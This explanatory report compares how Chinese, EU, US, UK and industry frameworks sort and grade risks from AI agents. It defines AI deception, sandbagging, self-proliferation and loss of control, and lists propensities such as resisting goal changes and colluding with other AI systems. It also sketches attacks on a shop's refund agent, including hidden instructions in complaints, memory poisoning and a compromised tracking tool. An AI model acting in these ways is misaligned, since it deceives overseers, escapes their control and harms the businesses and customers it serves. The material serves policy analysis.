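# How Chinese, EU, US, UK and Industry Risk Frameworks Classify AI Agents

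## What is being classified and what a risk taxonomy does

An AI risk framework is a document in which a government, standards body or company sets out the dangers of AI and the measures it expects people to take against them. Most frameworks contain a risk taxonomy, which sorts risks, or the systems that pose them, into named categories. The category affects which duties, tests and safeguards apply. For example, a product in one category may need a formal assessment before sale, while a similar product in another may need only a notice to its users.

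AI agents fit these schemes awkwardly. An agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that plans multi-step tasks and carries them out using tools, with limited human direction. Governments and international bodies have written about agents in quick succession. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compares thirteen instruments from late 2024 to mid-2026 in a working paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). China, the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and the large AI companies all have documents that bear on agents, but they do not all apply the label to the same thing.

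### Agents and embodied systems

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), bases its working description on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which describes an agent as a general-purpose AI that makes plans, adapts as it works through several steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. IMDA then breaks the agent into parts. A language model interprets requests and works out the steps. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits, and a memory stores information from earlier exchanges. Tools let the agent act on other systems, for instance by changing a database or making a payment, and protocols standardise how the agent communicates with those tools and with other agents. Permissions and other controls limit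 what the agent can see, use or change, and logs record what it did.

An everyday example is an online shop's customer-service agent, one of the types that *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes. When a customer reports that a parcel never came, the agent retrieves the order history, searches the shop's help pages, and then issues a refund or passes the case to a member of staff. A plain chatbot with the same model could explain the refund policy but could not take these actions.

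IMDA uses "action-space" for the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, and "autonomy" for how freely it decides what to do. The two can vary independently. A shop could let one agent issue refunds of any size but require an employee to approve each one, and let another choose its own way of working but only read orders. The first agent has the larger action-space and the second has more autonomy, so ranking them by autonomy alone would reverse the order produced by ranking them by action-space.

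An embodied system is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot, drone or vehicle. Its distinguishing parts are sensors, which detect its surroundings, and actuators, the motors and other mechanisms that move it. A robot vacuum cleaner's sensors include a camera or laser scanner, and its actuators drive its wheels and brush. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, describes the dangers of embodied systems in the same order, from sensing to action. Glare or an obstacle can distort what the sensors register, and a mistaken decision or a hardware fault can then injure someone.

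Agents and embodied systems overlap more than the examples suggest. Yang (2024), in *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议*, a talk on agent security, quotes the definition of an AI agent in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms. The definition covers any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts towards goals, so it includes both the vacuum cleaner and the refund agent. IMDA also lists controlling devices among the things an agent's tools can do. TC260 nevertheless puts agents and embodied systems in separate categories.

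Both depend on the distinction between a model and a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks, and a system as one or more models together with the other components that make them usable. The refund agent is a system. The language model inside it may come from a different company and may also run inside thousands of other products. Nannini and colleagues point out that EU law therefore regulates models and systems separately, with separate duties that may fall on different firms, even though the EU's AI Act has no legal definition of "agent". The unit of classification is the thing that receives the label, which can be a model, a system, a use, a single action or a failure.

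### Sorting and grading

Sorting puts items into kinds, while grading ranks them by severity or by the safeguards they require. A hospital sorts patients into departments by complaint, and its triage nurses grade them by urgency.

The history of the Chinese framework shows that sorting risks and grading them are separate operations. The 2024 edition already sorted risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European standards office in China, the 2025 edition refined the sorting and added principles for grading. In the current edition, TC260 sorts risks by their source and grades them by the setting of use, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of deployment. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks but do not rank them.

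The word "category" doesn't reliably show which operation a document performs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, presents nuclear "hazard categories" as a model for AI. Those categories are grades, since each carries its own set of safeguards. Other shared terms, such as "systemic risk", also differ in meaning between documents. Bengio and colleagues use it for a risk that arises from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations or society. The AI Act uses it for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A crosswalk, a table that maps one framework's categories onto another's, should not match these two entries just because they share a name.

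Frameworks also classify different stages between cause and harm. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The shop's agent paying out on forged complaints is a hazard, and the money the shop loses is the harm. Capabilities and propensities come before the hazard. A capability is something a model can do, such as writing a convincing false message, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as reporting a task as finished when one step has failed.

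Testers measure a capability by giving the model every help and recording the best it can manage. They measure a propensity by putting the model in a realistic situation and recording what it does unprompted. Neither result is enough to determine the risk. Bengio and colleagues also consider the deployment environment: how critical the surrounding systems are, through which channels the AI can affect them, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing may be able to create new computing resources for itself, which a customer-service chatbot has no opportunity to do. Two frameworks can therefore both be right when one grades a model as dangerous and the other grades a chatbot that runs on it as harmless.

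### Loss of control, deception and self-proliferation

Three failure modes test the taxonomies hardest, because each can begin with the AI system's own behaviour, without an attacker or a careless user.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some definitions are stricter than others. Bengio and colleagues require that a system operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, while *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer it. People can also lose control passively and gradually, by relying on AI for too many decisions.

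Deception is behaviour by an AI system that causes false beliefs in its users, developers or evaluators in a way that serves its task or goal. It includes sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of the model's abilities. An ordinary factual error does not count, however confidently it is worded, because the false belief serves no goal.

Self-proliferation means an AI system copying itself to other computers, or obtaining the resources to keep running there, without authorisation. Many documents call it self-replication or autonomous replication. Some divide it into separate risks. For example, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has one entry for self-replication and another for acquiring money, computing power or information beyond an agent's intended scope.

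### Absent, named, operative

A failure mode can have one of three statuses in a framework. It is absent if the framework does not mention it, named if the framework mentions it but attaches no test, threshold or duty to it, and operative if the framework attaches at least one of these.

Two frameworks can both include the term "self-replication" but require different things of developers, and a word search would not show the difference. Suppose one framework only lists self-replication as an emerging risk. A developer can then release a new model without doing anything about it. The other framework requires the developer to test whether the model can copy itself to an outside server, and to hold back the release if it can. Someone must then build the test and answer for the result, and an outsider can later check whether they did.

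Naming a risk still has some effect. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview for the state broadcaster CCTV, that the new Chinese framework is not mandatory law. But regulators can use it as a standard for assessing companies, Wen said, and a company that follows it may win customers' trust. This puts real pressure on companies, though it depends on whether a regulator uses the framework, and a company cannot know beforehand which of the many named risks the regulator will assess.

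Backer's comparison gives a reason to keep the levels separate. The thirteen instruments share words such as autonomy, oversight and accountability, but Backer's analysis suggests that this common vocabulary hides sharp differences in what the instruments do. Backer also allows that, conversely, where governments stress their differences, the operative texts may be more alike than the rhetoric implies.

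Legal force is separate from the level of coverage. A company's voluntary policy can make a failure mode operative by committing the company to stronger safeguards once a model passes a capability threshold (a set level of measured ability), but the company can rewrite that policy. A statute can mention a danger in its preamble without imposing any duty to address it. Even a binding duty may not yet be in effect, and the EU now has an important example of this.

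### The documents and their legal force

The main documents have four kinds of legal force. Authorities can enforce binding law. A standard is a technical text agreed by a standards body, and it is binding only where a law or contract requires its use. Guidance gives an authority's advice or its reading of the rules, and a voluntary policy is an organisation's own undertaking. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management initiatives for advanced AI remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

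The AI Act is binding and its high-risk class exists in law, but as of December 2026 most of the duties attached to that class do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI for employment decisions, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk rules do not apply until 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems fall into the class, but they are not binding. The Commission notes in the draft that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

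China's recent documents on agents are mostly guidance. Besides TC260's framework, three government bodies released the *Implementation Opinions* on intelligent agents in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the *Opinions* as the first Chinese text to treat the governance of agents systematically as its own subject, whereas earlier rules focused on generative AI. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* reports another text, from July, on deploying and using agents securely.

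The United States has no single national taxonomy, so readers have to assemble one from several sources. The best-known federal document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was still at version 1.0 in November, when Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, checked a set of controls against it. Saxton counts 72 items, which describe what an organisation should do, such as documenting its legal requirements, so the framework classifies management tasks more than agents. State statutes add legal categories, including California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Presidential orders and company policies supply the rest. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* says the country lacks a "common measuring stick". The proposal argues for a federal hazard scale, which is a reason to stress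 the gap, but the scattered documents support its description.

The UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation left AI to existing regulators, each applying shared principles in its own field. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models but does not assign them a legal class. It also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, which does not necessarily represent the views of any government and makes no policy recommendations. The UK's position has to be inferred from the white paper and from what the institute chooses to test.

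The table gives the versions current in December 2026, except for company policies, which each company revises separately. For those, it gives the 2025 versions that Bengio and colleagues counted. The last list independent of government comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

| Document | Issuer and date | Legal force | What it classifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | EU, 2024; amended July 2026 | Binding law; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later | Systems, largely by intended purpose; general-purpose AI models, by systemic risk |
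| Draft guidelines on high-risk systems | European Commission, May 2026 | Guidance, in draft | Systems, as high-risk or not |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models | EU, July 2025 | Voluntary code that supports compliance with the AI Act | Systemic risks of models |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, September 2026 | Guidance | Risks, by source, with separate grading principles |
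| Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents | Three Chinese government bodies, May 2026 | Guidance | Agents, as an object of policy |
| Security guidelines for intelligent agents | TC260, July 2026 | Guidance | Security tasks, from assessment to decommissioning |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST, 2023 | Voluntary guidance | An organisation's risk management tasks |
| Frontier AI statute (SB 53) | California, 2025 | Binding state law | Frontier models and catastrophic risks |
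| White paper on AI regulation | UK government, 2023 | Government policy, without statutory force | Uses, regulator by regulator |
| Frontier AI safety frameworks | Twelve companies, published or updated in 2025 | Voluntary policy | Mostly models, by capability threshold |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Security failures of agents |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO and IEC, 2022 | International standard | Terms, including "AI agent" |

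## China: sorting by source of risk, then grading by use, capability and scale

On 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Although the framework is only advisory, the committee drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre belonging to the CAC, research institutes and companies took part.

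### Three sources of risk

TC260 derives its three groups of risk from three descriptions of AI. Inherent risks arise because AI is an information technology, and its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities inevitably have flaws. Application risks arise because AI is also a tool, which people can misuse by accident or on purpose. Derivative risks arise because AI is a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, so it can disturb social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, or even slip out of human control.

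The inherent group has seventeen entries under four headings: models, algorithms, data, and computing facilities with their operating environment. The entries include hallucination (a model producing statements that do not match reality), training data of unknown origin, and backdoors in chips. The committee also lists a geopolitical risk, that certain countries will use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Although an embargo is not a flaw in a technology, the entry makes sense if the drafters wanted to cover everything AI depends on.

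The first entries in the application group are agents, embodied systems and the effects of AI on cybersecurity. These entries overlap because the first two are kinds of system and the third is a kind of harm. For example, TC260 lists an agent that attacks a network on its own under cybersecurity, though it is equally an agent risk. TC260 places models that deceive their evaluators in the inherent group, as a model risk.

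Sorting by source can also put the same failure in two categories. If an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory, the framework lists this under inherent risks, as a form of data poisoning, and again under agent risks, as memory contamination. Defective plug-ins also appear in both. The double entries make sense because different people can act at each point. The maker of a plug-in can repair it, while the business that runs the agent can stop the agent from using it. One of the framework's principles is to make clear what developers, service providers and users are each responsible for. However, when a failure is listed twice, each party may assume another has dealt with it.

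### Four agent risks

TC260 lists four risks for agents: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool calls, and memory. The online shop's customer-service agent can illustrate all four.

Identity and permission risks come from poor management of what the agent can access and in whose name it acts. An attacker may steal the agent's credentials or impersonate it, or the operator may give it too much authority. If the shop lets its agent log in with the finance manager's account, anyone who takes over the agent can do whatever the finance manager can. Even without an attacker, an agent with too much authority may carry out a sensitive operation that nobody meant to allow.

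In the framework, reasoning and planning risks come from limits in the agent's design, changes in its surroundings or malicious interference. The agent may misunderstand what its user wants, stray from a sensible course of action or start pursuing someone else's goal. If a manager asks the shop's agent to reduce complaints, its own reasoning might lead it to refund everyone who complained, even without an attacker or a faulty tool. A fraudster could also hide an instruction in a complaint to make the agent refund a different order.

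Tool risks arise when the agent calls an outside service. Attackers can hijack or poison the tool, or contaminate the data it returns, and too many requests can overload it. Suppose the shop's agent checks a courier's tracking service to see whether a parcel has arrived. An attacker who controls the service's answers can make every parcel appear lost, and the agent will pay out even though its permissions and reasoning are sound.

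Memory risks concern both the agent's short-term record of the current task and its long-term store, which it searches for entries similar in meaning to the current problem. The agent may keep information it should have deleted, its memories may become distorted, and attackers can contaminate or steal them. A false memory that a customer always qualifies for a refund can affect every later conversation with that customer, whereas a false tracking result affects one refund.

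These four entries roughly follow the parts of an agent, which helps engineers because each entry points to something they can inspect. They work less well for failures that arise between agents, since none covers several software agents acting together, although TC260 lists that danger for groups of robots. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of AI Safety in China's newsletter on Chinese AI policy, describes a separate 90-page report in which the committee maps agent risks onto four capabilities, including perception and planning. Framework 3.0 lists perception as an entry for embodied systems but not for agents.

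Agents are the only kind of system with their own appendix in TC260's framework. The appendix, called the "Agentic AI risk management framework", takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the appendix on grading. A company that runs an agent would therefore use the list of risks only as a starting point, and would also turn to the technical countermeasures for application risks, the guidelines for operators and the agent appendix. The framework has other guidelines for model developers, those who build and deploy applications, and those who use them.

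### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September 2024. An overview of the same name by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners describes a first group of intrinsic risks, such as bias, weak robustness and poor interpretability, along with risks from data, computing infrastructure and supply chains. Version 1.0 sorted application risks into four domains: networks, the real world, human cognition and ethics. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted at the time that the framework already discussed the dangers of the most advanced models at some length.

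The 2025 edition, version 2.0, added the third group, derivative risks. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that these include effects on employment and ethics, and that the new version also set out principles for trustworthy AI. Ethics was already one of the four domains in version 1.0, so part of this change moved existing material under a new heading. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, reported that the contributors to version 2.0 included influential technical bodies close to the government, as well as universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. It suggested that this range of contributors could make the framework a foundation for later policy.

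Version 3.0 gave agents and embodied systems their own entries. Wen told CCTV News that this reflects a structural change, in that the internet era moved activity from the physical world into computer networks, whereas agents now act in the virtual world and affect the physical one. This is only a partial explanation, because industrial software has controlled machinery for decades. The preface to TC260's framework gives a more specific reason. Over the previous year, models had become better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complex problems, and agents had become better at using tools and working across applications. Products such as personal assistants and phones with built-in agents had also brought these abilities to ordinary users, so more people could give software a task and leave it to choose the steps.

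### How the grading works

After sorting the risks, TC260 grades them by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and matches countermeasures to the grade. The scenario matters because an agent that misreads a request may cost a shop the price of a parcel, but in a hospital the same mistake could delay someone's treatment. Intelligence matters because a more intelligent agent can complete more steps before anyone notices an error. Scale matters because the effects of a minor fault add up when an assistant is on ten million phones.

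According to China Daily, Wen supports this approach by arguing that safety and innovation have no fixed balance point, and that the level of protection should depend on the specific risks people identify as a technology develops. Developers of harmless applications would then avoid the costs that developers of dangerous ones have to bear.

However, the three criteria do not produce a ranking until someone decides how to combine the scores. A highly autonomous agent in a single laboratory scores high on intelligence and low on scale, while a simple chatbot with a hundred million users scores the other way round.

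In July 2026, two months before it released version 3.0, TC260 proposed a draft national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), a China Briefing article for foreign businesses, describes the method. Developers and operators first classify an application by its scenario, such as finance or education; its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously; and its intelligence. They then grade it as low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major, based on how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. An appendix lists the risks to consider in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

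The overall grade follows the highest and strictest result. If a hospital's booking agent poses a low risk to information but a major risk to patients, because it can cancel urgent appointments, its overall grade is major. An average would understate the danger to patients. However, the rule also means that one dangerous function raises the grade of an entire application. This would give developers a reason to remove that function or move it into a separate product, which may be what the drafters want.

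The draft and Framework 3.0 use similar criteria for different purposes. In Framework 3.0, scenario and intelligence help determine the grade. In the draft, as China Briefing describes it, they help determine the class, and the grade depends on likelihood and severity. Scale is not one of the draft's three attributes, although having more users would presumably make the effects more severe. A company that has graded its agent under one document would therefore need to check the result under the other.

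Other Chinese schemes grade different things. AI Safety in China reported that TC260 issued guidelines in September 2025 for classifying and grading AI security incidents rather than products. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) describes an industry guide that grades AI assistants from L1 to L5 by the strength of their protection. Its top level is therefore the safest, whereas the draft standard's top level is the most dangerous.

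The deadline for comments on the draft is slightly unclear. China Briefing gives it as 13 September 2027 and remarks on the unusually long consultation. The year may be an error, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft's release on 15 July.

### The Implementation Opinions on agents

The CAC issued the *Implementation Opinions* on 8 May 2026 with the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans economic policy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. These bodies have more authority than a standards committee. The document defines agents, in Geopolitechs' translation, as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Much of the text promotes their use, with plans for technical research, common protocols and a registration platform that would give agents digital identities.

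Point 6 sorts decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those that require the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make autonomously. A personal assistant might sort emails without asking, request approval before paying a bill and leave the choice of a medical treatment to the user. Since one agent can be involved in all three kinds of decision, and the danger often lies in one particular action, classifying each decision suits agents better than giving the whole product a single label.

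Point 6 calls for clear boundaries, but the three government bodies did not say which decisions belong to which kind. Geopolitechs lists what this leaves open for product features, including whether an agent may delete files, submit government forms or approve loans. It is also sometimes unclear who counts as the user. When the online shop's agent refuses a refund, the user could be the shop that runs it or the customer talking to it, and they would probably draw the boundaries differently.

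Users also keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. These rights protect users well when someone can undo the action, such as by restoring an email to the inbox, but much less after an agent has sent money to a stranger. Reversibility would therefore be a natural test for which actions need advance approval, but point 6 does not mention it.

Under Point 11, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where companies may use agents in "sensitive sectors and key industries", and to apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the three bodies rely on companies' self-assessments, information reporting, management by platforms and industry self-regulation. The division depends on the scenario and the potential impact, so a very capable office agent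 with access to all of a company's files could fall into the lighter tier, although it would score high for intelligence under Framework 3.0.

The *Opinions* instruct government bodies on what to do about agents. A company acquires a duty only when one of those bodies acts on the instruction or an existing law already applies. The translated text supports a weaker reading than summaries such as Geopolitechs, which writes that sensitive sectors "will face" filing requirements, testing and recalls. Point 11 directs the authorities, not companies, to act in accordance with laws, regulations and security standards, so the power to demand a filing has to come from one of those. Point 13 encourages industry associations and large companies to write their own rules. Points 5 to 14, on security and governance, set no fines or deadlines.

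### One scheme for the whole chain

央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website, describes how the experts behind Framework 3.0 defend its breadth. They say that risk runs from data collection through training to deployment, and that a lapse at any stage can grow as it moves along. For instance, poisoned training data can distort a model, which then misleads an agent into making a bad payment. A single scheme lets an investigator follow this whole path, while separate schemes for data, models and products would each cover only part of it.

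They also argue that the framework can be updated quickly. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that worked on the framework, told 央广网 that continual revision keeps it in step with the technology. Its treatment of agents supports this claim. Wen dates the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks to the end of 2025, and the framework gave agents their own category and appendix by the following September, a pace that a legislature would struggle to match.

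The main objection to the framework is that it obliges nobody to do anything, which makes breadth and speed easier to achieve. Its entry on permissions, for example, lists excessive authorisation as a risk but does not define how much authority is excessive. One shop could cap its agent's refunds at a small sum while another added a paragraph to its staff handbook, and both could claim to have addressed the risk. Neither would face a penalty under the framework if it did nothing.

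Wang Zhiwei, one of the contributors and a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged to 央广网 that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. All three kinds of test are directly relevant to agents. Without them, a regulator has little basis for judging whether a company has dealt with these risks, however carefully the framework describes them. Li proposes that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators inspect a sample, but this system would need the tests that Wang says are missing.

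The reliance on guidance appears to be deliberate. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, observes that the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding laws after its rules on generative AI, and instead kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. Chinese companies do have binding duties under those earlier rules. According to China Briefing, developers had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC by the end of 2025, and filings under the various algorithm rules have passed 6,000. But these duties apply to generative services and algorithms. An agent may fall under them because of the model inside it, but they do not specifically address its permissions, tools or memory.

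The framework's categories are most likely to become binding through standards. AI Safety in China reports that TC260 published a plan in January 2025 for standards to implement version 1.0. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and the grading of applications. The *Implementation Opinions* support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. If one of these standards adopted the four agent risks and attached a test to each, companies in that sector would have to pass those tests. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news aggregator's summary from November, mentions planned legislation on data, computing power and important AI applications but gives no timetable.

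Yearly revisions to the framework make this route harder, because a standard can take more than a year to write. China Briefing points out that the five risk domains in the draft on grading resemble the categories of version 2.0. Agents are not among these domains, and an agent would be assessed mainly by its level of intelligence and under the task type "autonomous control". Two months after publishing the draft, TC260 replaced version 2.0 with version 3.0. Unless the committee revises the draft, the standard meant to make grading practical will resemble an outdated version of the framework.

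## The European Union: sorting systems by purpose and models by systemic risk

TC260 gave agents their own category in 2026, but the EU has none. The European Commission's official position is that the AI Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover agents (*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on the Commission's help desk for companies). The rules for AI systems and the rules for general-purpose AI models can therefore both apply to the same agent.

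According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. For the online shop's refund agent, the supplier has to consider what the agent is for, while the developer of the underlying language model has to consider what the model can do.

### How purpose decides a system's class

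The Act sorts AI systems into four levels. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers, the companies that put them on the market under their own names, have extensive duties. These include risk management, controls on training data, technical documentation, registration in a public EU database and monitoring after sale, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Transparency rules apply to systems that talk to people or generate content. For example, users must be told that a chatbot is not human. The Act leaves other systems largely unregulated. The European Commission (2025) cites an estimate that 85% of AI systems would be in this last group, but it dates from the drafting of the 2021 proposal, before ChatGPT existed.

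A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. This route covers many machines. The second is to have an intended purpose that matches a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area count, though the Commission can amend the list through a formal procedure.

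Nannini and colleagues apply these rules to common types of agent, including three that can share the same design. A customer-service agent has only transparency duties under the Act, unless it helps decide on credit or insurance. A recruitment agent that screens and ranks CVs is high-risk. A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software has transparency duties, although cybersecurity law may add others.

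One weakness of this scheme is that it imposes far heavier duties for the recruitment agent, which may only produce a ranked list, than for the coding agent, which could delete a company's customer database in seconds. Annex III lists uses that affect people's safety and rights, so an agent with a large action space can fall outside it.

The bans depend less on purpose. The Commission's help desk says the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people are particularly relevant to agents. The manipulation ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so even a provider with an innocent purpose may have to build in safeguards.

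### How the draft guidelines treat agents

The draft guidelines of May 2026 are the Commission's most detailed account of the high-risk class. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. Secure Privacy still expects regulators to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it would need to document its reasons.

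The rule on linked systems matters most for agents. The European Commission treats several linked systems as one when their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and it extends this principle to agents that together serve a high-risk purpose. Suppose a company sells a recruitment product in which one agent collects applications, another extracts each candidate's qualifications, and a third ranks the candidates. All three would belong to one high-risk system, even though the agent that collects applications would look harmless on its own. Horion, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, welcomes the rule because it stops companies from splitting a system into parts to avoid the high-risk class.

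Providers can normally exempt a listed system if it does only minor work. Article 6(3) of the Act gives four grounds:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
- it prepares material for a later assessment.

The Commission's examples show how narrow these grounds are. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for could qualify, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" could not, because the label is a value judgement that may affect the decision. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates characteristics such as reliability or performance at work, never qualifies for the exemption. Providers assess for themselves whether a system is exempt, and authorities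 can ask to see the assessment.

The draft is inconsistent about whether parts of an agentic system can use this exemption. The Commission denies it to linked agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose (paragraph 75) and allows it for separable procedural functions (paragraph 76). But paragraph 90 excludes any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", with no condition about separability. Read literally, it could deny the exemption to an agent that only files applications into folders, because that agent works alongside others. Excluding only agents whose functions aren't separable would fit the Commission's stated aim of preventing evasion, but a cautious provider can't rely on that reading until the final text appears.

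Having a person approve the output doesn't lower the class either. Even if a recruiter must approve every ranking, the agent's purpose is still to rank candidates. The Commission also points out that human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, so it can't exempt a system from that class. A person's role matters only as evidence that the agent's task is minor. An agent that gives an official the relevant legal provisions may be doing preparatory work, but one that recommends a result in a particular case is not. China's *Implementation Opinions* instead sort decisions by whether the user or the agent makes them. If an employer replaced automatic rejections with human approval, the decision would change category in China, but the agent would stay in the same class in the EU.

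The draft also limits what providers can achieve with their terms of service. If a developer advertised a general assistant with a video of it shortlisting job applicants but forbade recruitment in its terms, the European Commission would disregard the exclusion because the advertising promotes that use. The intended purpose can also include high-risk uses that nobody mentioned. This happens when a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude such uses in its contracts, instructions and sales materials, particularly if the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the result as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed, multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes.

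### When a model carries systemic risk

For general-purpose models, the Act starts with a number. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps, to train it. Developers often estimate this figure with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold of 10²⁵. Its developer would have to notify the Commission but could argue that the model is an exception.

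This test has the advantage that a developer can apply it before anyone has measured what the model can do, but it reveals little about agents. Connecting a finished model to a web browser and a bank account greatly increases the harm it could cause without adding to the training total.

The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data, the number of its users and its results in evaluations. The criterion on evaluations covers the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission writes on its help desk that these factors "can be decisive".

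Counting tools as a property of a model is odd. The refund agent's payment tool belongs to the shop's system, and the model's developer may not know it exists. The criterion works better for developers that sell a model together with a browser or a program for running code. For other models, the Commission would have to consider the tools that customers are likely to add.

The developer of a model in the systemic-risk class must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties are among the Act's heaviest, and they apply whatever the model's customers use it for. The developer of a model used in a coding agent may therefore have these duties even if the agent is not in the high-risk class. A high-risk recruitment agent may run on a small model whose developer has none of them.

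### How the Code of Practice assesses a model

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to assess systemic risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models does so in its chapter on safety and security. Developers that follow the chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as help with making a weapon;
- loss of control, which concerns people's ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
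- cyber offence, such as automated attacks on computer networks;
- harmful manipulation, such as the large-scale use of deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour.

They must also look for other systemic risks that their own model may pose, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

Developers then examine the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as possible sources of these risks. Capabilities include autonomous operation, long-term planning, tool use and self-replication. Propensities include acting against human intentions, resisting changes to its goals and colluding with other AI systems. Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, and depend on its access to tools and computing power and on how closely people supervise it.

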